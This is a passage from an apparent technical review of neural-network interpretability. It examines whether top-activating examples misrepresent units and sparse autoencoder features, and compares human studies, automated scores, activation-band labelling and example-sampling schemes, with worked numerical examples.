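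This steep fall might occur because the references give little information about what produces milder activations. Alternatively, the references might be equally informative across the range, but the smaller difference between the query images makes any error in the participant's judgement more likely to lead to a wrong choice.

A simple model gives a sense of how much the smaller difference could matter on its own. Assume that a unit's activations follow a bell curve, and that the two query images lie z standard deviations above and below its centre. Assume also that a participant estimates every activation with the same typical error, however strong or weak the activation is. Their accuracy is then

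accuracy = Φ(c·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c measures how precise their estimates are. Setting the accuracy on the easy task to 80% gives c ≈ 0.23, which determines the rest.

| Query images | Distance from the centre (z) | Accuracy with equally good understanding throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 3.6 | 80% |
| 99th percentile | 2.3 | 71% |
| 95th percentile | 1.6 | 65% |
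| 85th percentile | 1.0 | 60% |

Even a participant who understood the unit equally well at every activation level would lose nine points at the first step. Real activations may not follow a bell curve, and a longer upper tail would make the loss greater. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that mild activations follow a different pattern from extreme ones, but it does show that extreme references leave people poor at comparing milder photographs. A user who gets 80% or 90% right on extreme photographs shouldn't expect to do as well on the rest.

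### Was the harder task fair?

Zimmermann and colleagues consider another possible problem with their test. Most photographs might form one large hump in the distribution of a unit's activations, while a few form a small, separate hump at the far end. The two humps might reflect different behaviour, such as a response to texture in general and a special response to dogs. Reference images from the small hump would then be largely unrelated to query images from the large one, making the task unreasonable.

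To check for this, the researchers plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units. Each distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the harder query images belong to the same peak as the easy ones, so one would expect the unit to behave similarly for both.

The evidence is a little indirect, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet and the harder tests used the two versions of ResNet-50. A bigger problem is that a single peak doesn't imply a single kind of behaviour. For example, a hypothetical unit might respond strongly to dogs and moderately to cars. Dogs make up 0.5% of the photographs and have an average activation of 4. Cars make up 2.5% and average 2, and everything else averages 0. Within each group, activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The combined distribution has one peak, near 0, and falls smoothly from there, even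 though the groups are spread very unevenly along it.

| Position in the ranking | Dogs | Cars | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 6,700 | 99% | 1% | Almost none |
| At the 99th percentile | 9% | 51% | 40% |
| At the 95th percentile | Under 1% | 12% | 87% |

All nine reference photographs would almost certainly show dogs. At the 99th percentile, half of the query images would show cars, and the references give no information about cars. A plot of the activations would look just like those that Zimmermann and colleagues describe, so their check cannot rule this case out. Someone would have to look at what the photographs in each activation band show.

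The test is still a fair test of the explanation. If milder activations do reflect different behaviour, an explanation made of extremes leaves that behaviour out, and people's failure to predict it reveals the omission. The explanation would still have been inadequate if the activations had formed separate humps, though the diagnosis would have been different.

### Replacing the participants with a formula

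Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a formula that uses DreamSim, a model tuned to match human ratings of how similar two images look.

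Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query image q and a set of reference images E. A plus sign marks the images with high activations and a minus sign those with low ones. The formula computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

D is positive when the strong query image looks more like the strong references, relative to the weak ones, than the weak query image does. The researchers convert D into a probability of choosing correctly, using one constant fitted to human results for 5% of the units. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of query images.

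Across units, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Because the roughly 30 human responses per unit were noisy, even a perfect score could reach only about 0.82. The researchers also tested whether the score could predict accuracy in advance. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 new participants. People were most accurate on the high-scoring units, less accurate on randomly chosen units, and least accurate on the low-scoring units.

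The formula compares only how the pictures look, without identifying what a unit responds to. Since it predicts so well which units people find easy, people may be doing much the same thing. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training. Its units have learned nothing, but many seem to depend on colour, which makes their top images easy to match. A high score therefore shows that the images at one extreme look alike and differ from those at the other, but not that someone who has seen them could predict the unit's activation for other photographs.

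Because the score needs no human judges, the researchers could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Most of the difference between models came from their least interpretable units. The researchers also ran a version with query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, but the standard score, like the standard human task, uses extreme examples for both the explanation and the test.

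Automated scores can also have weaknesses that human tests lack. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts that can inflate such scores for explanations of language models.

### A comparison still to be made

In all three human experiments, the reference photographs came from the extremes. Borowski and colleagues varied how many images participants saw, and Zimmermann and colleagues varied the query images, but neither group tested references from the middle of the range or from an image path. The results therefore show a weakness of extreme examples, but not that representative ones would do better. More recent human tests may not fill this gap. For 100 sparse autoencoder features, a pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models rate how clearly sets of four generated images conveyed a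 shared concept. A set can convey a clear concept and still lead people to wrong predictions, as the nine dogs would for the unit that also responds to cars.

A direct test would vary the references and the query images independently. One group of participants would see eighteen extreme photographs, and another would see eighteen photographs spread over several labelled activation bands. Both groups would then judge the same query pairs at each of the four difficulty levels. The smaller activation differences at the harder levels would therefore affect both groups equally, so any gap between the groups would come from the references. A third group would see no references, to measure how well people can guess from the query images alone.

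Extreme references should still work better on the easy task, since they most resemble its query images. If representative references are worth the extra effort, they should work better at the 99th percentile and below, especially for units that respond to several different things. If they work worse there too, either the milder photographs contain no pattern that people can recognise, or people cannot take in so much variety at once. Giving some participants more time and more images would help distinguish these explanations.

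Such an experiment would be cheap by the field's standards. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used 63 participants for each network and type of reference, and paid each participant $2.79. Testing two types of reference at four difficulty levels with groups of the same size would take 504 participants, or about $1,400 in payments before platform fees and rejected sessions. The researchers have also released their query images, explanations and human responses, so results from the group with extreme references could be checked against existing ones.

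## Do activations below the maximum carry meaning or noise?

In image classifiers, researchers have found recognisable content through the middle of many units' activation ranges, but little close to zero. Studies of language models more often describe weak activations as noise, although some of that noise looks like a broader version of the concept found in the strongest activations. If the photographs that activate a unit only moderately have nothing recognisable in common, that may be why people do badly on them, and adding them to an explanation would make it longer without making it better.

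### Labelling each activation band

Automatic methods for labelling units have mostly used only the highest activations. Network Dissection (2017) takes the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and finds the concept that best matches the image regions where they occur. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended this approach to the full range of activations. They mainly studied the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise places. Their photographs came from ADE20K, where image regions have labels such as "sky" or "car".

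The method records a unit's activation at every position in every image and discards the zeros. The k-means algorithm then sorts the remaining values into five clusters so that each value is close to its cluster's average. Because the values are single numbers, each cluster covers one continuous range, called an activation band.

For each band, the method marks the positions where the activation falls inside it, and compares them with the positions where a concept L appears:

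overlap(L) = (positions in both the band and L) / (positions in at least one of them)

Both counts are totals over all the images. If a band covers 1,000 positions, "street" covers 1,500 and the two share 500, the overlap is 500/2,000, or 0.25. A search then tests combinations of concepts to find a better match for the band. It starts with the best single concepts, joins others to them with OR, AND or AND NOT, and keeps the best few results at each step. The final label has up to three concepts, such as "(street OR pavement) AND NOT sky".

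An earlier version of this search took more than an hour per unit for the top activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues made it practical for five bands by estimating the best score each combination could reach and skipping those that couldn't score highest. This reduced the average number of combinations they had to score in full from about 39,700 to 129, and the time to less than two minutes.

In many units, the labels became more specific as the activation rose. One unit responded to streets throughout its range, but in increasingly specific settings. Weaker activations also tended to fall on the surroundings of whatever produced the strongest ones. Another unit had unrelated labels in different activation bands, including windmill, closet and amusement park.

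Such mixtures seem to be common. Earlier researchers, using only the top activations, had judged that 31% of units responded to unrelated concepts. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five bands, they put the figure at about 85%. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and five labels also offer more chances for a mismatch than one. Splitting the range into ten or fifteen clusters revealed little more, with fewer than about 30% of the labels being new.

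### Default labels and the masking test

The search always returns a label, even for a band with no pattern, and a high overlap doesn't prove that the label is meaningful. If a band and a label each cover a random 40% of all positions, they share 16% and together cover 64%, so their overlap is 16/64, or 0.25. In ResNet18, the average overlap was 0.27 for the lowest band and 0.09 for the highest. The lowest band's overlap was probably higher because the band and its labels both covered large parts of the images.

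La Rosa and colleagues looked for a better sign of meaning by applying the method to networks that had never been trained. Every band in these networks received a label like "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few labels recurred from unit to unit. The search produces these default labels when activations are random. The researchers call a band in a trained network unspecialised if it receives one of them.

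To find out whether the network uses its weaker activations, they also removed one band of activations at a time and counted how often its prediction changed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, explains that if the network recognised concepts only by its highest activations, removing those should change far more predictions than removing weaker ones.

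| Band | Predictions changed by removing it | Unspecialised in ResNet18 (with ReLU) | Unspecialised in DenseNet161 (without ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 9.7% | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 13.8% | 0% | 5% |

The default labels cluster around zero in both networks. In ResNet18, a ReLU removes all negative values, so the activations nearest zero are in the lowest band. The layer tested in DenseNet161 allows negative activations, so zero falls in the middle of the range, and the middle band is almost always unspecialised. Strongly negative activations in that layer usually have specific labels. A representative explanation of such a unit should therefore include its negative end, and could give little space to activations around zero.

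The masking test is weaker evidence of meaning than it first appears, because a band can affect the output without corresponding to any concept that the search can identify. In ResNet18, the lowest band is unspecialised 93% of the time, yet removing it changed 9.7% of predictions, about 70% as many as removing the highest band. This may be partly because many small values add up. A thousand activations of 0.1 have the same total as ten activations of 10, so setting either group to zero removes the same amount from the sums that later layers compute.

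The number of values in each band matters too. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, nearly as many as removing the whole top band. The lower bands almost certainly contain many more values, so each strong activation matters far more than each weak one, even if the bands have similar total effects. A more informative test would shuffle the weak activations between images, which would keep their usual total but break any connection with what the images show. If predictions changed as much as before, the network must have been using that connection.

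La Rosa and colleagues also tested the labels by hiding everything in an image except the regions that match a band's label. They then compared the unit's activations with those for the full image. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, was 0.62 for the third band, 0.53 for the fourth and 0.58 for the highest. Labels in the upper middle of the range therefore seem about as closely tied to the unit's activations as labels at the top. The lowest band scored 0.64, but its broad labels leave more of the image visible, which makes a high score easier.

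### A bias that the top images hide

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, set up a case in which they knew what a good explanation should reveal. They trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In part of the training data, squares always appeared on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the rest, shapes appeared in random positions. With 40% of the data biased this way, position matched class about 60% of the time, because randomly placed shapes also matched a third of the time.

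They then examined the output unit for "square", whose activation is the network's raw score for that class. The six images with the highest activations all showed large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. They also randomly sampled six images with activations near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. The network evidently treated a position on the left as partial evidence for a square.

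Six images are a small sample. If position played no part and the shapes were evenly spread, three non-squares would all be on the left about one time in 27. But O'Mahony and colleagues saw the same pattern at other levels of bias. A separate analysis also found traces of position in the layer before the output, which were absent in a network trained without the bias.

If being on the left simply added a fixed amount to every score, squares on the left should have dominated the top of the ranking. They didn't, which suggests that the network relies on position mainly when the shape is unclear. Extreme examples would be a poor place to look for this bias, since the network's confidence in the shape is highest there. Accuracy on unbiased test images wouldn't have revealed the bias either, because at this level it slightly improved the network's performance.

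O'Mahony and colleagues then used mid-range images to reduce biases in two larger classifiers. One classifier labelled celebrities in the CelebA collection as blonde or not blonde. Only 0.8% of its training photographs showed blonde men, so it learned to associate blonde hair with women. The other classifier separated waterbirds from landbirds in the Waterbirds collection, where the background usually matches the type of bird.

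For CelebA, the researchers selected the 2,000 training images with activations closest to zero for each class, which gave 3,839 different images. These made up 2.4% of the training set but included 55% of the images the classifier got wrong. The researchers removed images whose labels did not match the output of a second AI model, sorted the rest into three clusters, and looked at 50 images from each. Images in the first cluster mostly had odd lighting or other unusual features, and those in the second showed women with hair between blonde and brown. The third cluster showed people who were clearly blonde but had short or tied-back hair or other features that the classifier associated with men. The researchers then retrained only the classifier's last layer, using balanced data from this third cluster.

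The table compares the results with those of two other methods. GEORGE clusters all the training images instead of only the mid-range ones. DFR also retrains the last layer, but needs someone to label groups, such as blonde men, in advance. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group on which the classifier is least accurate.

| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
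|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8% | 95.4% | 68.4% | 98.1% |
| GEORGE | 53.7% | 94.6% | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| Retraining with mid-range images | 85.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 97.3% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 97.0% |

The large gains for the worst groups show that the mid-range images contained useful information about what the classifiers had learned. Selecting them also seems to have mattered, because the researchers found no meaningful clusters when they grouped all the CelebA images. But they didn't run the same procedure on top-ranked images, so the results don't show exactly how much of the gain came from the choice of range.

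The results also apply only to output units, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work. An output unit's activation is near zero for images near the classifier's decision boundary, which are a natural place to look for mistakes and shortcuts. A hidden unit has no such boundary, and in ResNet18 the activations near zero were the least informative.

### Weak activations in language models

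Weak activations are easier to interpret in language models because the input is a short piece of text. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. One sparse autoencoder feature activated most strongly on words such as "bombs" and "weapons", nearly all in passages about nuclear weapons. It activated less strongly in passages about troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack reported in Israeli media, and a threat from Pakistan.

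Kerrigan and colleagues present this as an example of low activations being noisier, but they also describe the weaker passages as being about international conflict more broadly. If that description is right, the feature may represent conflict in general and activate most strongly on nuclear weapons. All six of the weaker examples they show came from world news articles, and the classifier labelled all six correctly, though one fits this reading less well because it concerns a prime minister returning to politics. Someone who saw only the top examples would call this a nuclear weapons feature and wouldn't expect it to activate on a passage about troops.

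Another feature in the same study has more mixed activations. The strongest are on text about the Space Shuttle. The weaker ones include mentions of a private spacecraft and two space probes, which are clearly related, but also the verb "shuttled" in a passage unrelated to space. Kerrigan and colleagues count a mention of the USS Enterprise as another miss because they take it to mean the aircraft carrier. But the passage, "like something from the uss enterprise", may well refer to the starship in Star Trek, since it comes from a science and technology article and the next example also mentions Star Trek. How much noise a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how broadly they read the examples.

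*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker activations also included similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the feature's label for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations all fit their labels well. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to label, so the result may not hold for a typical feature.

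On such a scale, a feature that responds to a concept by degrees will always seem to fit its label less well as its activation falls. A passage about another bridge in San Francisco can't score 3 for "Golden Gate Bridge", even if the feature responds to such bridges consistently. If an activation band contains mostly 1s and 2s, the concept may be broader than the label. Mostly 0s may indicate noise or a second concept that the label leaves out.

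The same team had earlier studied a much smaller language model, in which one feature responds to Arabic script. They could check this label without relying on anyone's judgement, because a computer can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up 25% of the text where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. It made up only 0.13% of the training text, so even where the feature was barely active, Arabic script was about 190 times more common than usual. A 25% match would normally count as a poor fit, so the fit at each activation level means little unless it is compared with the base rate.

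There are several possible reasons why weak activations are less specific. A feature's strength may represent how much of a property is present. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, includes in its definition of a linear feature that scaling the feature up or down should represent different levels of intensity. Strength could also reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present, which might explain a weak response to "shuttled". Or the sparse autoencoder may have separated the model's activations imperfectly, so that traces of other concepts leak into the feature.

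Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, mention low confidence and imperfect autoencoders as possible sources of spurious small activations. They offer this only as one possible explanation for why a text and its translation share more active features as the text gets longer. There is some evidence from the smaller model that training plays a part. The team trained a second copy of the model from a different random start and found a very similar Arabic feature whose weak activations were more specific. At least some of the nonspecific weak activations in the first feature therefore depended on the particular training run.

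Researchers could separate these explanations further by asking people to rate how closely each text relates to the concept and how ambiguous it is, without showing them the activation. If activation strength represents degree, it should rise with relatedness even among unambiguous texts. If it represents confidence, it should fall as ambiguity increases. Activations caused by leakage should vary between autoencoders trained on the same model.

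### How much of the effect comes from weak activations

Kerrigan and colleagues, citing Anthropic's earlier work, describe low activations as both noisier and less important. This is usually a fair assumption for any single input. In the small model with the Arabic feature, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so an activation of 6 has about three times the effect of an activation of 2. Most of the Arabic feature's total activation also came from text in Arabic script, even though many of its weak activations did not.

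Weak activations can have a larger total effect than strong ones if there are enough of them. For the invented dog-and-car unit from the previous section, multiplying each group's share of the photographs by its average activation gives 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 for dogs and 0.025 × 2 = 0.05 for cars. Cars would account for two and a half times as much of the unit's total activation as dogs, even though none appear in its top images.

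This weighting is easy to compute for any unit and would help researchers decide which activation bands to include in an explanation. It is only a rough guide in a deep network, where later layers can amplify a small activation or suppress a large one. Researchers could measure each band's effect directly by removing one band of one unit at a time and recording the change in the output, both in total and per input. The masking test in ResNet18 came close to this for images, but there still seems to be no comparable breakdown for features in a large language model.

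## How can a representative set of examples be chosen?

A set of examples can be representative of a unit in at least four ways. It can be typical of the dataset, so that its mix of images matches what the unit usually receives. It can cover the activation range evenly. It can include every kind of input the unit responds to, such as both cats and cars. Or it can show the boundary of the unit's response, with inputs that look alike but produce very different activations. A thousand images could do all of this, but most explanations show about ten, so each image chosen for one purpose leaves less room for the others.

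### Ten images out of 10,000

Suppose a collection contains 10,000 images. A unit's activation is near 0 for 9,000 of them, spread evenly between 1 and 4 for 900, and spread evenly between 5 and 10 for the remaining 100. Those 100 images are 80 dog faces and 20 car wheels. The wheels all have activations between 5 and 7, where dog faces are equally common. The table shows how many images of each type an explanation would contain on average.

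| Selection method | Near 0 | 1 to 4 | Dog faces | Car wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten at random | 9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One from each tenth of the ranking | 9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| One from each tenth, leaving out images near 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One from each step of 1 in activation | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Five from each of two clusters in the top 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

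The top ten images are all dogs. If the wheels were instead mixed randomly through the top 100, the top ten would contain two on average, but about one time in ten they would contain none.

A random sample of ten images describes the dataset accurately but the unit poorly, because about a third of the time none of the ten would activate it. Sampling by percentile, with one image from each tenth of the ranking, gives the same averages as random sampling, because nine tenths of the ranking is near 0. Removing the inactive images first helps, but strong images make up only a tenth of the remaining ranking, so nine of the ten sampled images still have activations between 1 and 4.

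Dividing the activation range into equal steps and choosing one image from each includes more of the strong images. (The total in the table is nine because no image falls between 4 and 5.) This method includes at least one wheel three times out of four. However, it is sensitive to outliers. If a single image had an activation of 30, the steps would have to be 3 wide, and half of them would be empty.

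Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a compromise between random and equal-step sampling to explain features in language models. They sort a feature's activations into 20 bins, and give each activation in a bin of n activations the weight

w = 1/n^α, with α = 0.9

Setting α = 0 makes every active input equally likely to appear, as in random sampling, while α = 1 makes every bin equally likely, as in equal-step sampling. For the example's 1,000 active images and bins 1 wide, α = 0.9 would make between five and six of the ten images strong, compared with one under random sampling. The bins that Golimblevskaia and colleagues call quantile bins presumably hold different numbers of activations, because true quantile bins would hold equal numbers and the weights would have no effect.

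Another option is to sample at random from a longer list of top inputs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compare their own methods with a baseline called MaxAct\*, which picks 15 inputs at random from those that produce a feature's 1,000 highest activations. In the example, the top 1,000 would be every image that activates the unit, so the 15 would contain 13 or 14 mild images and one or two strong ones. But their dataset had 2.3 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), so the top 1,000 activations are only about one for every 2.3 million tokens. A list of fixed length can therefore cover a unit's whole active range in a small dataset but only its highest activations in a large one.

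### Finding the different kinds of input

Clustering is the only method in the table that guarantees a wheel, but it needs a way to decide which images belong together. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used the network itself for this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. They call the different kinds of input that activate a unit its facets.

For an output unit such as "bell pepper", "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and recorded the activations of 4,096 neurons in a late layer for each one. It reduced the 4,096 numbers for each photograph to 50 and then to 2, which placed similar photographs near each other on a flat map, and used k-means to divide the map into ten clusters. It then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started feature visualization from this blurred average instead of from random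 noise. For "grocery store", the results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. An explanation made of real images could use the same clusters and show the photographs nearest each centre.

For each hidden unit, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune clustered the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the facets differed more and more, first in pose and colour and later in the type of object.

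The method always produces ten clusters, however many kinds of input the unit responds to. If a unit responds only to dogs, the method will divide the dogs by pose or background. Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar problem for synthesised images in their 2019 survey: if two examples have to differ, it is unclear how much and by which measure.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) instead groups inputs by what causes the activation. Because a unit adds up its weighted inputs before any ReLU, each term of the sum is the exact contribution of one earlier unit. Suppose a dog face and a wheel both give an activation of 6. For the dog, 5.5 might come from an earlier unit that responds to fur and 0.5 from one that responds to spokes, while the reverse might be true for the wheel. The two inputs would then have clearly different lists of contributions despite having the same activation.

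Bağcı and colleagues collect the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and list the contributions for each region. They scale every list to the same length so only the pattern of contributions matters. They then cluster the lists with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically and leaves out ambiguous cases. They replace the unit with one subunit per cluster, dividing the incoming weights so the subunits always add up to the original unit.

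They tested the method on DINOv2, a vision model. For each unit, they chose the single concept that best explained it and used that concept to predict the unit's activation on new images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.10 for the original units and 0.34 for the subunits. The test covered the whole activation range, so clusters found among the strongest activations also helped explain weaker ones. But a kind of input that never ranks among the strongest activations can't form a cluster, so the method would miss the cars in the earlier dog-and-car example.

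Golimblevskaia and colleagues similarly cluster texts by which earlier parts of a language model contributed to the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 1.05 clusters in the first layer and 4.5 in a later one. Some of these clusters may be variants of one concept, but the difference between layers suggests that no fixed number of clusters would suit the whole model.

### Prototypes and criticisms

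Showing five images of dogs and five of wheels illustrates what the unit responds to, but wrongly suggests that both are equally common among its strongest images. In 2016, Kim and colleagues proposed a method that accounts for how common each kind of example is. It summarises a dataset with a few typical examples, called prototypes, and a few criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

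The method chooses prototypes that make the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) small. The MMD measures how much two sets of examples differ, using a function k(x, y) that is large when x and y are similar. For n examples x in the dataset and m prototypes z,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

This is the average similarity within the dataset, minus twice the average similarity between the dataset and the prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. It is smaller when the prototypes resemble many of the examples without duplicating each other.

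For the top 100 images in the example, suppose k is 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The formula then simplifies to the sum of squared differences between each kind's share of the dataset and its share of the prototypes.

| Prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Eight dogs, two wheels | 0 |
| Ten dogs | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 |
| Five dogs, five wheels | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 |

By this measure, ten images of dogs are a better summary than five of dogs and five of wheels, even though someone who saw only the dogs would not learn about the wheels. The set of images most typical of the dataset can therefore differ from the set that best covers every kind of input.

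Criticisms are meant to fill such gaps. Kim and colleagues find them with a second function:

w(x) = (average similarity of x to the dataset) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

With ten dogs as prototypes, w is +0.2 for every wheel and −0.2 for every dog. The value is positive when the prototypes under-represent images like x and negative when they over-represent them. Kim and colleagues choose examples with values far from zero in either direction, and favour variety among them. For explaining a unit, the positive values are more useful because they show what is missing from the prototypes.

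The MMD ignores activations, so if the method were applied to all 10,000 images, nearly every prototype would be an image that doesn't activate the unit. A researcher would have to apply it to the active images alone or to each activation band separately. It would be simpler to show five dogs and five wheels, with a caption giving their shares of the top 100 as 80% and 20%. Since the caption gives the proportions, the images only have to show variety.

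### Near misses

None of these methods searches for the boundary between images that activate the unit and images that don't. Showing that boundary requires near misses, which are images that resemble the strongly activating ones but barely activate the unit, such as dogs seen from the side for a unit that responds to dog faces.

Language-model researchers mainly use near misses to test explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that randomly chosen inactive texts make a weak test. Most features activate on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text is unlikely to contain the word that a feature responds to. It therefore can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest using texts that activate a similar feature. The tests in *Massive Activations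 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) include up to 50 such texts per feature, all of which leave the feature being explained inactive.

The explanation itself could include the same texts. For images, a researcher could search for the photograph with an activation near 0 that is most similar to each strong example. Two or three such pairs would take up about half of a ten-image explanation, but they would show how images that activate the unit differ from similar ones that don't, which strong images alone cannot show.

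### Comparing sampling schemes

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways to choose examples for more than 500 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B, a language model. For each feature, they showed 40 short texts to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it to describe what the feature responds to. The texts were the feature's top-ranked examples, a random sample of the texts that activated it, or a sample drawn equally from different parts of the ranking.

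They then tested how well the descriptions distinguished 100 active texts from 100 inactive ones, taking ten active texts from each tenth of the ranking. In the detection test, a model uses the description to predict whether a text activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, it predicts whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding test converts the description and the texts into lists of numbers and checks whether the description is closer to the active texts than to the inactive ones. The table shows median scores, and guessing would score 0.5.

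| Source of the examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each slice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a description of a random feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and slice-based sampling scored about the same, as expected, because both give the same average mix once the inactive texts are removed. Top examples did slightly worse on two tests and slightly better on the third. These differences are small compared with those between features: with top examples, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83. In a separate comparison, showing 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, so the choice of examples mattered about as much as showing four times as many.

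The medians also don't show that sampling from the whole range made some descriptions much more accurate and others much less accurate. One feature responded to "buffer" in various senses, but also to "buff" and "Buffy". The description from top examples mentioned only buffers and had a detection accuracy of 74%, while the one from the whole range also covered the other words and reached 93%. For a feature related to food, the top examples led to a clear description with 89% accuracy, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, with 54% accuracy.

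The choice of test examples also affects which scheme scores best. Paulo and colleagues point out that the disadvantage of top examples would disappear if the test used only the strongest activations. Someone who samples test examples evenly across the activation range is assuming that weak activations matter as much as strong ones.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues got their best results overall with top examples, but these came from 2.3 billion tokens, whereas their examples from the whole range came from 24 million. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the sampling scheme from the effect of dataset size.

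More recent work suggests that scores for individual features are too unstable to settle the matter. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, each time with a different random draw of active texts. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share below 0.5 counts as poor. For detection, this share was 0.18 in one language model and 0.07 in another. On three of their four tests, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

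Average scores were much more stable, so the medians from Paulo and colleagues can still support a mild general preference for sampling across the active range. But a single score isn't enough to tell which scheme suits a particular feature. A researcher would need to repeat the draw several times for each scheme and check that the difference between schemes is larger than the difference between draws.

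Researchers still choose examples in different ways. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) interprets each feature from the 50 image patches that activate it most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explains each feature using up to ten of the texts that activate it most and five from each quarter of its active range. For the unit with dogs and wheels, that mixture would give about twelve images that activate it strongly and eighteen that activate it mildly, but would have only about a one-in-three chance of including a wheel.

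### The same unit on different datasets

All these methods choose from one collection of inputs, and a different collection can suggest a different meaning for the same unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an earlier language model. BERT's final layer summarises a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They then looked in four separate collections for the sentences that most activated each neuron.

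The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described a historical event. In the top sentences from novels, someone took out or handled an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list looked like good evidence for one clear meaning, but the meanings had nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four text collections they studied.

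Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself has a special meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons for the illusion. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's representation space. Similar sentences lie close together within that region, so the furthest ones in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. People also differ in how readily they see patterns, and one annotator reported almost three times as many patterns per list as another.

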